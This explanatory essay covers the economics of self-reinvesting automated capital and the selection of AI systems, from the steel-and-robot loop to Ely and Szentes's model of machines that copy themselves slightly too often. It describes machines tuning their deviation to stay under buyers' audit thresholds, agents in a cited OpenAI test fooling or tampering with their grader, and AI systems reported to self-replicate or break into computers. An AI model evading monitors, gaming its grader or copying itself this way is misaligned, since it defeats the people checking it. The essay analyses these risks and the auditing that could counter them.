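In the model, nobody spends the 30 that each company pays for software, and profits that owners don't consume drop out of the market. In a whole economy, a software supplier might spend its 30 on chips, and an owner might spend her profits on a data centre. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect more sectors to make the problem worse, because layoffs in one would cut spending in the others. They are right about sectors that sell to households, but a sector that sells machines would gain customers as automation spread.

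In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas includes investment and finds that much depends on it. His essay begins with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over the fishing and picking, so the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day, though its machines could produce 10,000.

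Imas also gives a numerical example with no investment, in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. When labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to 5 percent, output falls from 100 to about 52. In another version, investment starts at 15 percent of output and would have to rise above 50 percent to keep output at 100. Imas considers such a rise unrealistic unless many more profitable investments appear. Without it, output falls to about 37.

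He doesn't expect the economy to shrink in practice, partly because people keep finding new things to want and partly because governments would probably step in. But investing more than half of output is implausible mainly for owners who care about fish, and software that reinvested all its earnings would routinely try to do it.

### When companies do the buying

A robot maker earns revenue when a company orders a robot, just as a carmaker does when a family orders a car. If households cut their spending and companies raise their investment by the same amount, total sales don't change.

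The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, takes this to its limit. He imagines extremely advanced technology in a world where governments leave markets alone. His starting point is the earnings that all companies together keep for themselves:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to households that own or lend capital − depreciation − taxes

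Suppose output is 100. Companies pay 50 in wages, 15 to owners and lenders, and 10 in taxes, set aside 20 to replace worn-out equipment, and retain 5. If wages and the payments to owners and lenders both fall to zero, companies retain 70. Households lose 65 in income, but if companies spend the whole 70 on new machines, sales still come to 100.

In such an economy, Pueyo writes, demand would consist only of companies' own investment, which "would serve no purpose". He expects this because companies that retain more of their earnings can grow faster, so a company with no effective owner, or one owned by another company, would have an advantage over one that paid households. But he doubts that the economy would grow fastest if each company pursued its own fastest growth.

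Pueyo's sums balance only if companies spend what they retain, and he doesn't show that they would. Say's law holds that production creates the income to buy what it produces. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, illustrates it with Joe, who makes shoes, and Sally, who makes pizza. Each can pay for the other's goods with their own. But if neither is sure that the other will buy, both may pick wild berries instead.

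Automated companies could have the same trouble. A mine orders robots only if its software forecasts higher steel sales, and the robot maker buys more steel only if its software forecasts more orders from mines. The same machines might therefore support rapid growth or stand idle, depending on those forecasts. Companies already reduce this risk with multi-year contracts, which software could sign too. Edhan and Hellman's condition for automation to finance itself, described earlier, doesn't settle whether the machines would stand idle, because their model assumes that companies sell everything they can make.

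Kotlikoff worries more about too little saving than too little spending. In a model he built with three other economists, the young save out of their wages and the old spend what they saved. Better software raises wages at first, then lowers them, so the young save less and the economy runs short of equipment. In one simulation that Imas describes, the stock of equipment falls by 65 percent and national income ends up 4.2 percent lower than it began. Software that never retired to live off its savings wouldn't cause this shortage, so self-reinvesting capital would sustain output better than human savers do, whatever that output was used for.

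### The steel-and-robot loop

In his Slate Star Codex post, Alexander gave the simplest example of companies that need no human customers. One company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product for money, or for the other's product if the price is low enough. He wondered whether the two might keep trading until they filled the universe with steel and robots.

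Alexander gave no numbers, so suppose that a robot lasts a year and mines 3 tonnes of steel in that time (as in his example, steel comes straight out of the ground). Building a new robot takes 2 tonnes. A mine with 100 robots produces 300 tonnes a year. If all of it goes into new robots, the mine can build 150 to replace the original 100, so the number of robots grows by 50 percent a year.

The companies can do this with ordinary money and without selling anything to a person. At $1,000 a tonne, the mine sells its steel to the robot maker for $300,000. The robot maker adds no markup and charges $2,000 a robot, so the mine can buy 150. Replacing its old robots costs the mine $200,000, which leaves it a profit of $100,000. The next year's sales come to $450,000, so the companies need either lower prices or more credit, which an automated bank could supply.

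If people take some of the steel, for bicycles perhaps, the stock grows more slowly. The table starts with 100 robots.

| Share of steel people take | Yearly growth in robots | Robots after 10 years | People's steel in year 1 | People's steel in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5,767 | 0 tonnes | 0 tonnes |
| One fifth | 20% | 619 | 60 tonnes | 310 tonnes |
| One third | 0% | 100 | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
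| Two fifths | −10% | 35 | 120 tonnes | 46 tonnes |

Growth stops when people take a third of the steel, because the remaining 200 tonnes only replace worn-out robots. If they take a fifth instead, they get less at first, but from the fourth year on they get more each year than if they had taken a third from the start. Heavy reinvestment can therefore be very good for people, as long as they eventually take something out.

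In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann described an economy that works like this. In his model, companies make goods out of other goods, doubling all the inputs doubles the output, and land and labour never run short. Workers receive only what they need to live, and everyone else reinvests their entire income. *Introducing Formalism in Economics*, an account of the model, compares its workers to draft animals, with their food as one more input, like fuel.

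Von Neumann proved that such an economy can grow at a constant rate with constant prices, and that its fastest possible growth rate equals its interest rate. In the steel example, both rates are 50 percent, because 2 tonnes invested in a robot become 3 tonnes a year later. So a lack of customers who buy for pleasure doesn't by itself rule out profit or growth. But von Neumann described an economy already growing steadily, and didn't show how companies with mistaken expectations would reach steady growth. He also made the large assumption that the supply of land is unlimited.

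The economist Michio Morishima later added consumption to the model, as HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* explains. If only owners consume more than necessities, the rule is

growth rate = interest rate × share of profit reinvested

In the steel example, the profit is 100 tonnes. If people take 60 tonnes, 40 percent of the profit is left, and 40 percent of 50 percent is the 20 percent growth in the table.

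An economy that needs workers at least has to feed them, even if it treats them as draft animals. If each robot needed a human minder who used up half a tonne of steel a year, the loop would grow by 25 percent instead of 50, and part of its output would always go to people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that machines have needed human labour alongside them, which has kept them from multiplying explosively. It describes a future industrial base that mines its own materials, assembles its own robots and makes the chips that control them. That economy wouldn't need the minder, so the half tonne of steel could go into robots as well.

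### Coal and iron without end

Economists argued over a similar loop more than a century ago. Marx had made tables showing how an economy could grow if capitalists reinvested part of their profits. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky made his own versions and concluded that demand could rise while people's total consumption fell. In one of his tables, the wage bill shrank by a quarter every year and everything produced still sold.

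Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quotes Tugan-Baranovsky's most extreme passage, which imagines that machines have replaced every worker but one, who keeps them all running. If the capitalists also restrict their own consumption, companies produce coal and iron to produce more coal and iron, until the minerals run out. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that this might sound like nonsense. He thought companies would fail to sell their goods only if industries grew out of proportion to one another, for example if robot makers expanded faster than mines.

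In *The Accumulation of Capital*, Luxemburg asked for whose sake all this production would take place. Capitalists who behaved as the tables implied would build machines only to build more machines, which she called an "untiring merry-go-round in thin air". She also objected that Tugan-Baranovsky had treated sums on paper as proof about real economies, writing that the tables could continue for as long as the ink and paper lasted.

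Karl Kautsky, a leading German Marxist, had already explained why machine-making could look independent of consumption when it wasn't. He did so in *Theories of Crises* (1902), which reviewed Tugan-Baranovsky's book and which Luxemburg quotes at length. A peasant household once grew its own flax and made its own linen. By Kautsky's time, hundreds of businesses might contribute to one shirt, including makers of rails and steam engines. Machine-making had grown enormously, but its purpose was still to produce goods like the shirt. People in an old industrial country could miss this because the country sold its machines abroad, where others used them to make shirts.

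Bukharin added that machines also produce goods, as well as replacing workers' spending with spending on fuel. A bigger machine industry equips textile mills to make more linen, which somebody has to buy. He granted that people could in principle produce coal and iron solely to make more coal and iron, but thought this would have the same economic importance as making the last worker spit at the ceiling all day.

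Tugan-Baranovsky was right about the arithmetic, as the steel example and von Neumann's model show. Kautsky and Bukharin were probably right about the factories of their time, which made machines mainly because people wanted shirts, bread and train journeys. Luxemburg's question is a good reason to doubt that human capitalists would behave as the tables implied, since it is hard to see why they would want to. It gives much less reason to doubt that software with a rule to reinvest would behave that way, since the software could keep building machines even if nobody benefited.

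### Why anyone would build one

Alexander doubted that a closed loop would arise, for a reason close to Luxemburg's. He argued in the Slate Star Codex post that the first companies had to sell to people because there was nobody else to sell to, the next companies sold to those companies, and so on. A rich person could pay for a loop that served nobody, but Alexander couldn't see why anyone would, so he expected such loops to form only by accident.

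This overlooks an ordinary motive for building such a loop. An investor in the steel-and-robot loop turns 2 tonnes of steel into 3 every year, and she can sell some whenever she wants to pay for a holiday. For her, the loop is an excellent investment that has no outside customers yet. It becomes pointless only if she never withdraws anything, or if the right to withdraw passes to software. So people could build such loops on purpose without wanting a pointless one.

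She needs an outside buyer when she wants cash, and a loop whose members have always sold to one another may not have one. The robot maker will take her steel as long as it expects orders. If it loses confidence when she sells, the price may fall before she is paid.

As an example of an accidental loop, Alexander mentioned two pricing programs that raised their prices in response to each other until a book about fly genetics was listed for more than $20 million. This shows how quickly automated rules can diverge from what people want, but a seller can set an asking price without making a sale. The steel-and-robot loop has to deliver robots and pay for steel every year, which is much harder to do by mistake.

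Alexander also worried that small errors could add up across a hundred layers of suppliers. A mine at the top of the chain would drift much further if the errors all pointed the same way. A hundred one-degree turns in the same direction add up to 100 degrees, which points slightly backwards. If each turn is equally likely to go left or right, the typical total is about 10 degrees.

Customers also correct some errors. A bakery that gets poor flour switches mills, so the errors most likely to build up are those customers can't see or have no reason to pay to fix. Even if these errors build up, the money still comes from people at the end of the chain. If they stopped buying, the mine a hundred layers up the chain would lose its sales. A drifting supply chain might serve people badly, but unlike the steel-and-robot loop, it couldn't keep running without them.

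### Economies that put investment first

Countries have held back consumption to build machines. In 1928 the Soviet planner Grigory Feldman calculated that if a country used more of its machines to make further machines, people would have less to consume at first and more later, as in the steel table. Stalin's first five-year plan, which began that year, put coal, steel and machinery ahead of food and clothing. By Western estimates, household consumption fell from about four-fifths of output in 1928 to little more than half in 1937. Industry grew fast, and millions of people starved in the famine of 1932 and 1933.

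The Soviet case shows that an economy can expand for years while consumption gets a shrinking share. It is much weaker evidence that profit-seeking companies would do the same, because the Soviet state ordered machines whether or not they were profitable. Soviet growth also slowed sharply from the 1970s, even though investment stayed high, because the returns on that investment had fallen.

China is a closer comparison because many of its investors want a profit. Investment has been more than 40 percent of Chinese output in most years since the mid-2000s, roughly twice the share in the United States, while household consumption has been around 40 percent or less. But a high investment share doesn't show that machines are producing for other machines. Chinese household spending grew several-fold over that time, and much of the investment went into apartments, which count as capital although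 people live in them. Many of China's factories also sell to foreign consumers, so Kautsky's point about old industrial countries applies here too.

Ralph Mao argues in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* that such booms have always ended because companies stop investing when investment is no longer profitable. Until now, investment has depended on people to stay profitable. Cars, for example, raised productivity elsewhere by letting people travel, and those people then came up with new products and methods. If AI could supply the new ideas, a boom in machines might continue without consumers. Mao doesn't test this explanation against the Soviet or Chinese record, and returns could have fallen for simpler reasons, for example because the most useful railways had already been built.

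He suggests three signs to look for. The economy would grow strongly despite high unemployment and low inflation, household consumption would fall as a share of output, and profits would come increasingly from sales between businesses. Falling household consumption is weak evidence on its own, as China shows, but an ordinary boom would not easily explain all three signs together.

Spending on AI is still small beside household consumption, which makes up about two-thirds of US output. The five largest US technology firms are forecast to make roughly $760 billion in capital investments in 2026, which would be a little over 2 percent of output if they spent it all in the United States. Reich cites a much larger sum, $3.2 trillion of AI deals in the first half of 2026, but it includes takeovers, which change who owns existing companies without creating demand for steel or chips.

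The AI spending may still matter a good deal for growth when other parts of the economy are weak. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US research group, said in a briefing that this was the case and that the AI spending was fragile. He thought high share prices were supporting demand more than the data centres themselves, because people spend more when their shares rise. So part of the boom's effect still passed through households.

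### Whether capital pays out more than it absorbs

In 1989 the economists Andrew Abel, Gregory Mankiw, Lawrence Summers and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way to tell whether a country invests too much. It compares two totals for the whole economy:

net payout from capital = income from capital − investment

Income from capital means profits, interest and rent before deducting wear, and investment includes replacing old equipment. If the net payout stays well above zero year after year, people are getting more to consume from capital than they put into it. If it stays well below zero, people could invest less and consume more, both now and later.

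Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to capital. If it invests 25, capital pays out 15. If it invests 45, capital absorbs 5 more than it earns, which workers have to cover from their wages. Abel and his colleagues found that capital paid out more than it absorbed in the United States in every year from 1929 to 1985, and in six other large economies from 1960 to 1984. The result depends partly on what is counted as income from capital. Rent on land and some of the earnings of self-employed people don't strictly belong there, and leaving them out lowers the payout.

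If people take a fifth of the steel in the steel-and-robot loop, the payout measured by the test is positive, at 60 tonnes in the first year. If they take nothing, the mine earns 300 tonnes and invests all of it, so the payout is zero. The test is inconclusive at zero, but the loop is clearly wasteful, because someone could take a tonne for a bicycle without anyone ever consuming less.

The test is limited in a fully automated economy, where there are no wages and all income comes from capital. A closed economy can't invest more than it produces, so the payout can't fall below zero, however little people receive. The warning sign would be a payout that shrank toward zero as a share of output. Even a large payout might be spent on luxuries for a few people, which the test wouldn't detect because it counts only total consumption.

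For a single company, the nearest equivalent is free cash flow, the cash its operations bring in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. If a company's operations bring in $100 billion and it spends $120 billion on data centres, its free cash flow is −$20 billion. It must borrow, sell shares or use its savings, because its operations don't yet bring in enough to fund its growth. Anthropic had a similar shortfall in 2025, though much of its spending went on renting computers rather than buying them.

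A company with negative free cash flow isn't necessarily wasting money. Building a railway takes years of spending before the first passenger buys a ticket, and some railways then repay their investors handsomely. Negative free cash flow at one company also doesn't mean that the economy as a whole is investing too much, since the $120 billion is revenue for chip makers and builders, who may pay large dividends. The company might also borrow to pay dividends while its free cash flow is negative.

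Positive free cash flow doesn't prove that people benefit either. A company could use it to buy other companies or save it to build more data centres. To find out whether the money reached people, one would have to trace it to someone who could spend it.

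## How competition can favour machines that make more machines

The steel-and-robot loop leaves people with nothing only if its owners never take any steel out, which few investors would choose. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes how an economy could reach that outcome without anyone choosing it. In the paper's model, software controls how much of a machine's output becomes new machines and copies itself onto each one. If a copying error makes one machine build slightly more copies than the others do, and buyers can't tell the difference, its descendants spread. This is market selection, as in the earlier examples of savers and traders, but among machines.

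### Hardware, electricity and food

The model economy has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good, such as food. Companies combine hardware with electricity, and each unit they produce can become either a new machine or a unit of food. Machines last for one round of production, so companies have to replace them every round. Nature supplies one unit of electricity per round. People own it, sell it to companies and spend the money on food.

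Suppose *H* machines produce 4*H* ÷ (1 + *H*) units of output. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, because they all share the same electricity.

| Machines in use | Output | Replacement machines needed | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with one machine. A second adds only 0.67 to output but costs 1 to replace, and with three machines, replacement takes everything. (The paper's proofs also require the first sliver of hardware to be almost infinitely productive. This simple formula breaks that condition, but it has the same two outcomes.)

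In the best plan, machines, food and electricity all cost 1 per unit. A company pays 1 for a machine and 1 for electricity, then sells one new machine and one unit of food, so it breaks even. People earn 1 by selling their electricity and spend it on the food.

The machine-only economy makes 3 units instead of 2, so output would appear 50 percent higher if every machine were counted at its old price. But at the model's own prices, machines and electricity are worth nothing in that economy. People still own all the electricity, but they can't earn anything by selling it.

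Each machine's software has a setting, *h*, for how many copies of itself the machine makes. The machine then uses its remaining capacity to make food. In the best plan, *h* is 1 for every machine. People still decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can unplug any of them, which Ely and Szentes consider a best case for humans. But people can't rewrite the software.

Ely and Szentes then consider adding a few machines with a different setting, too few to affect prices. If those machines multiply faster than the ordinary ones, the original arrangement is unstable.

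### What buyers can see

If buyers can read the software, each setting can have its own price. Suppose they pay 1 for a machine with a setting of 1 and nothing for one with a higher setting. A machine set to 1.01 uses electricity worth 1 to make 1.01 worthless copies and 0.99 units of food. Its owner loses 0.01 even if she got the machine for free, so she switches it off, and it leaves no descendants.

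Ely and Szentes prove that the best plan can survive in this way, but it survives only if buyers pay less for machines with high settings. If they pay 1 for every machine, the owner of the 1.01 machine sells 2 units of output for 2 and breaks even like everyone else. She has no reason to switch it off, and the variant spreads even though anyone could read its software.

If buyers can't see the settings, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. A machine set to 1.01 then gains 1 percent on the others each generation, and one that makes only machines doubles. The best plan can't survive either of them. The machine-only economy, however, can survive a small invasion, because each machine there gets just enough electricity to make one copy of itself. A machine that set aside a tenth of its output for people would leave only 0.9 copies, and its line would die out.

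Ely and Szentes regard a middle case as the most realistic. Before buying a machine, people see a reading of how many copies its parent made. The reading is the true number plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. Ordinary machines make one copy each, so their readings fall between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*, and buyers pay full price for any machine with a reading in that range.

The worst that can happen to a variant is that buyers scrap all its copies whenever its reading is above 1 + *a*. On average, it then leaves at least this many copies that buyers treat as normal:

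*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

*G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no greater than *x*. The formula therefore multiplies the number of copies by the chance that the reading looks ordinary. If the result is above 1, the variant outgrows the ordinary machines.

Suppose *a* is 0.1 and the errors follow a triangular distribution, which peaks at zero and falls in a straight line to nothing at −0.1 and 0.1. Buyers catch a machine set to 1.01 only if the error is above 0.09, which happens 0.5 percent of the time. The variant therefore leaves about 1.005 copies (1.01 × 0.995), a gain of about 0.5 percent per generation.

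A smaller deviation produces fewer extra copies, but the risk of detection falls faster. A setting of 1.005 would produce half as many extra copies at a quarter of the risk. However accurate the reading is, some deviation is small enough to be worthwhile. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless buyers can see the software perfectly, the machine-only economy is the only stable outcome.

### How long an invasion would take

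The proof shows that a variant can spread, but perhaps extremely slowly. The table shows how many generations a variant would need to go from one machine in a million to one in a hundred. The figures for noisy readings assume that errors have a triangular distribution and that buyers scrap every machine with a reading outside the normal range.

| What buyers see | Variant's setting | Gain per generation | Generations needed |
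|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 100% | 14 |
| Nothing | 1.01 | 1% | about 930 |
| A reading accurate to within 0.1 | 1.01 | about 0.5% | about 1,900 |
| A reading accurate to within 0.01 | 1.0001 | about 0.005% | about 184,000 |

The settings in the last two rows are close to the best a variant can do against those readings. A variant's greatest gain is roughly *a*² ÷ 2, so a reading ten times as accurate makes the invasion a hundred times slower. Greater accuracy doesn't change the final outcome in the theorem, but it gives people much more time to react.

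The length of a generation matters just as much. If machines last three years, 1,900 generations take more than 5,000 years, but software that copied itself onto existing computers every day would take about five years. The invasion could also go faster if buyers paid less for machines they found suspicious instead of scrapping them, because larger deviations might then succeed.

### Errors, suspicion and audits

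The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error changes smoothly, so it must fall to zero at the edge of the range. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely, buyers catch a machine set to 1.01 in 5 percent of cases instead of 0.5 percent. The bound is then 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, and the proof fails. That alone doesn't prove that the best plan is safe, but if buyers do scrap every machine whose reading is out of range, the variant shrinks by 4 percent per generation, and other settings above 1 fail too.

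The paper also allows errors with no upper limit, such as those that follow a bell curve. An ordinary machine could then in principle produce any reading, so buyers never reject anything. A machine could make two copies, give a reading far beyond any ordinary error, and still sell for full price. Real buyers would surely suspect something, but buyers in the model are certain that every machine on sale is ordinary until a reading makes that impossible.

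Buyers could stop the variant from spreading by being slightly stricter. Suppose errors are triangular, *a* is 0.1, and buyers scrap every machine with a reading above 1.08 instead of 1.1. They would lose 2 percent of ordinary machines but 4.5 percent of those set to 1.01. The variant would then leave about 0.96 copies for every 0.98 left by an ordinary machine, so its share would shrink. No single buyer has a reason to adopt the stricter limit, because nearly every machine she scrapped would be a good one. But everyone would gain from a shared rule, even after paying for the wasted machines.

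Buyers in the model also see only one reading, from a machine's immediate parent. Machine buyers could keep pedigrees, as dog breeders do. The typical error in this example is about 0.04, too large for one reading to reveal a deviation of 0.01. Averaging about 70 readings from machines of the same line would reduce the error to 0.005, small enough for a deviation of 0.01 to raise suspicion. An auditor would need records of which machine made which, and a disclosure rule could require sellers to keep them.

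The assumption that people can't rewrite the software matters even more. They could do so without understanding it if they kept a trusted copy of the original. If they reinstalled that copy on a randomly chosen one in a hundred machines each generation, the variant's gain of 0.5 percent would become a loss of 0.5 percent. In the machine-only economy, where machines and electricity are free, anyone who could reset a machine to make food would earn an easy profit.

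The proofs show that a small invasion of the best plan can grow while prices stay fixed, and that a small invasion of the machine-only economy can't. They don't show how an economy would move from the best plan to the machine-only outcome. During that transition, prices would change and food would become scarce. People would notice well before food ran out, but by then they might depend on machines they couldn't repair or replace.

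### Natural selection or domestication

A year before the model, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) argued more broadly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will be subject to natural selection. It requires only that individuals differ, that some survive and multiply better than others, and that they pass on their traits, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. He expects companies and governments to hand decisions to whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly bound by morality. Animals sometimes evolve to help their relatives or those who return favours, but Hendrycks doubts that the same tendencies would protect people from AI far more capable than they are.

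The Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that such an extreme conclusion needed a formal model, like those common in biology and economics. Ely and Szentes supplied one, but for a narrower claim. Their machines only make slightly too many copies of themselves, and don't compete with people or want power.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI may meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, yet many breeds have become gentle because people have for generations killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated as long as people decide which systems to copy or discard, and they expect people to select against selfishness. They don't think domesticated AI is necessarily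 safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and may build AI for war.

They argue that market competition doesn't have to change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards.

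These examples show that competition doesn't always reward danger, but they are less reassuring about the machines in Ely and Szentes's model. Everyone can see a plane crash, and investigators can usually find its cause. A machine that makes 1 percent too many copies harms nobody in particular, and buyers can't recognise it. In the model, intelligent buyers pursuing their own interests still favour the wrong machines by mistake.

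Boudry and Friederich reply to a similar point about opaque AI that breeders succeeded without knowing any genetics, though crops such as the potato occasionally turned out poisonous. But a breeder could watch a dog for years before letting it have puppies, whereas the buyers in the model see only one noisy reading, by which time the machine has already copied itself.

Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI could become very dangerous if it went feral, copying itself and competing for resources without human supervision. Self-reinvesting capital would by definition fit much of that description, since software would decide which machines to buy and which to replace. People might still guide that selection as customers, if the machines sold mainly to them. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent software might plan its own development rather than evolve blindly. But such planning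 would protect people only if the software gave weight to what people wanted.

### An experiment with selection

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested how selection changes AI agents that don't know it is happening. Each run had twenty agents, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, they answered an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. An agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

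In one market, agents paid 500 for each wrong answer. In another, they paid nothing for wrong answers but 1 for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one and gave it an altered copy of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

| What the market charged for | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
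|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Nothing (random removal) | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy fell in the market that charged for tokens, although nobody had asked for bad arithmetic. Agents that wrote less saved money, but those that skipped their working usually got the answer wrong. Surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator." Rewriting the instructions didn't cause the fall on its own, because accuracy tended to rise when the researchers removed agents at random. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

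Boudry and Friederich's standard would count these agents as thoroughly domesticated, because people set the payments and controlled all the copying. Even so, the agents they bred were nearly useless. The agents earned full price even for wrong sums, which few customers would keep paying for long. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor performers are less likely to succeed where somebody checks the work. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about tasks that people rarely check than about things customers usually do check, such as bookkeeping or bread.

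### How close AI is to going feral

In an April 2026 paper, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. They pointed out that developers select AI for intelligence, which might make it harder to control, whereas breeders select animals for traits like milk or fur, which don't have that effect. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they propose complete and centralised human control over the copying of AI systems.

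In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. This shows that greater skill doesn't always lead a program to try to escape, but chess programs don't have bank accounts or buy computers, so they are weak evidence about agents that do.

They also disagree about who selects. Müller and his co-authors argue that when anyone can copy and modify a model, no central breeder is in charge, and some users will select for addictiveness or for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that dogs never had a central breeder either, and that many owners with different tastes are less likely to produce one dominant type. He is right if their tastes differ, but if all the owners want higher profits, thousands of separate decisions could push in the same direction, as they did in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market.

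Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that such tests carry some risk but repeats that breeders relied on them for millennia. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks some will probably get loose eventually and expects a long contest between them and defenders, like the one over computer viruses.

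Much of this dispute is about how close present systems are to evolving on their own, and neither side offers a way to measure this. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators assess the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, and set measurable thresholds for intervening.

### When selection rewards helpfulness

Lo and Zhao (2026) use another mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* to show that selection can also favour machines that help people. They start from the fact that related AI systems share software and computers, so one fault can stop them all at once. If people restore the helpful systems first, helping people gives a system some protection against these shared failures.

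Suppose each AI system in a line spends each year either making one copy of itself or helping people. Every fourth year, a fault stops the whole line, and people restore only the systems that had been helping. A line that never helps disappears at the first fault, and one that always helps never grows. Selection favours a line in which half the systems help each year over either extreme. Such a line grows by half in each of the three good years and then loses half its systems, so it ends the four years about 1.7 times as large as it began.

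But if people restored half the systems at random, the line that never helped would do best, ending up four times as large. General gratitude would also benefit machines that do nothing for people, so someone has to find out which machines helped. That takes effort, and since everybody shares the benefit, each person has a reason to leave the work to others.

The advantage also disappears once machines can recover without people. Self-reinvesting capital with savings, spare chips and a repair contract would hardly need rescuing. Even where selection still favours giving people some help, Lo and Zhao find that this help may not be enough for them to survive.

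They also find that harsh penalties can backfire when people can't judge AI accurately, because an AI may then gain more by looking helpful than by helping. They cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The machines in Ely and Szentes's model can't interfere with the auditor's readings. If they could, the errors would no longer be random, and averaging 70 readings might only make the auditor more confident in a false result.

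### The hollow economy

Buyers in these models fail to detect bad machines because they lack information, but buyers may also decide that the information costs too much. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling quickly, while the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because checking takes human time and experience. More tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and companies gain by using systems they haven't checked.

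A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to write fire-safety plans for buildings. Each plan costs 5 to produce, and an engineer charges 60 to check it thoroughly. One unchecked plan in ten has a fault that eventually causes 800 of damage, but the company pays only 100 of that. Tenants, neighbours and insurers bear the rest.

| | Plan checked | Plan not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the plan | 5 | 5 |
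| Checking it | 60 | 0 |
| Average damage the company pays for | 0 | 10 |
| Company's total cost | 65 | 15 |
| Average damage others pay for | 0 | 70 |
| Total cost to everyone | 65 | 85 |

A careful company has to charge at least 65, while a careless rival can charge 15. If customers can't tell the plans apart, the careful company loses its business, even though its plans cost society less. It could compete only if companies had to pay at least 600 of the 800 for each fault.

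Catalini and colleagues call the cost that falls on others a "Trojan Horse" externality. If it spreads widely enough, they expect a "hollow economy", in which measured output is high but people get little real benefit. The machine-only economy has a similar gap because people can't buy anything useful, whereas in a hollow economy they keep buying things that are worse than they appear. The AI agents that sent strangers invoices for work nobody had ordered attempted a crude version of this.

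A company might use a second AI to check the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots, in which case the check creates false confidence. The AI shopkeeper and AI chief executive in Project Vend had this problem.

Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can check the work. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, and companies are automating those tasks first. They cite a finding that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 percent, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. That is evidence of fewer beginners, but it will take years to see whether a shortage of experts follows. Simulated practice might also train people faster than routine work did.

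The argument is weakest where customers can judge quality for themselves, like the bakery that switches mills when its flour is poor. Better monitoring tools could also make checking easier, and Catalini and colleagues list them among the forces that could prevent a hollow economy. They don't show that checking will always fall behind, and the outcome could easily differ between industries.

If checking did fall behind, Ely and Szentes's slow invasion would speed up, because a variant's largest possible gain grows with the square of the error in buyers' readings. If machines became complicated enough to double that error from 0.1 to 0.2, the gain would rise from about 0.5 percent to about 2 percent per generation.

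## Competition with households for electricity, chips and land

A machine can leave people worse off just by using something they also need, even if it doesn't copy itself too often or fool its buyers. A data centre and a block of flats can draw on the same power station, and a factory that makes memory for AI servers could make it for phones instead. When supply can't grow quickly, the input goes to whoever pays more. People can then lose access to goods while total output rises, as in the earlier example, where the software's bids for chips forced the care company to close.

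### Korinek's framework

Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek dropped this distinction in his conference slides *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). In his framework, people and artificially intelligent agents both absorb resources to maintain themselves, improve and multiply, and both supply labour and respond to incentives. The same mathematics describes an entity that seeks satisfaction and one that seeks growth. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, "but the basic economic function is the same." Korinek also noted in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) that a machine doesn't need consciousness to absorb resources.

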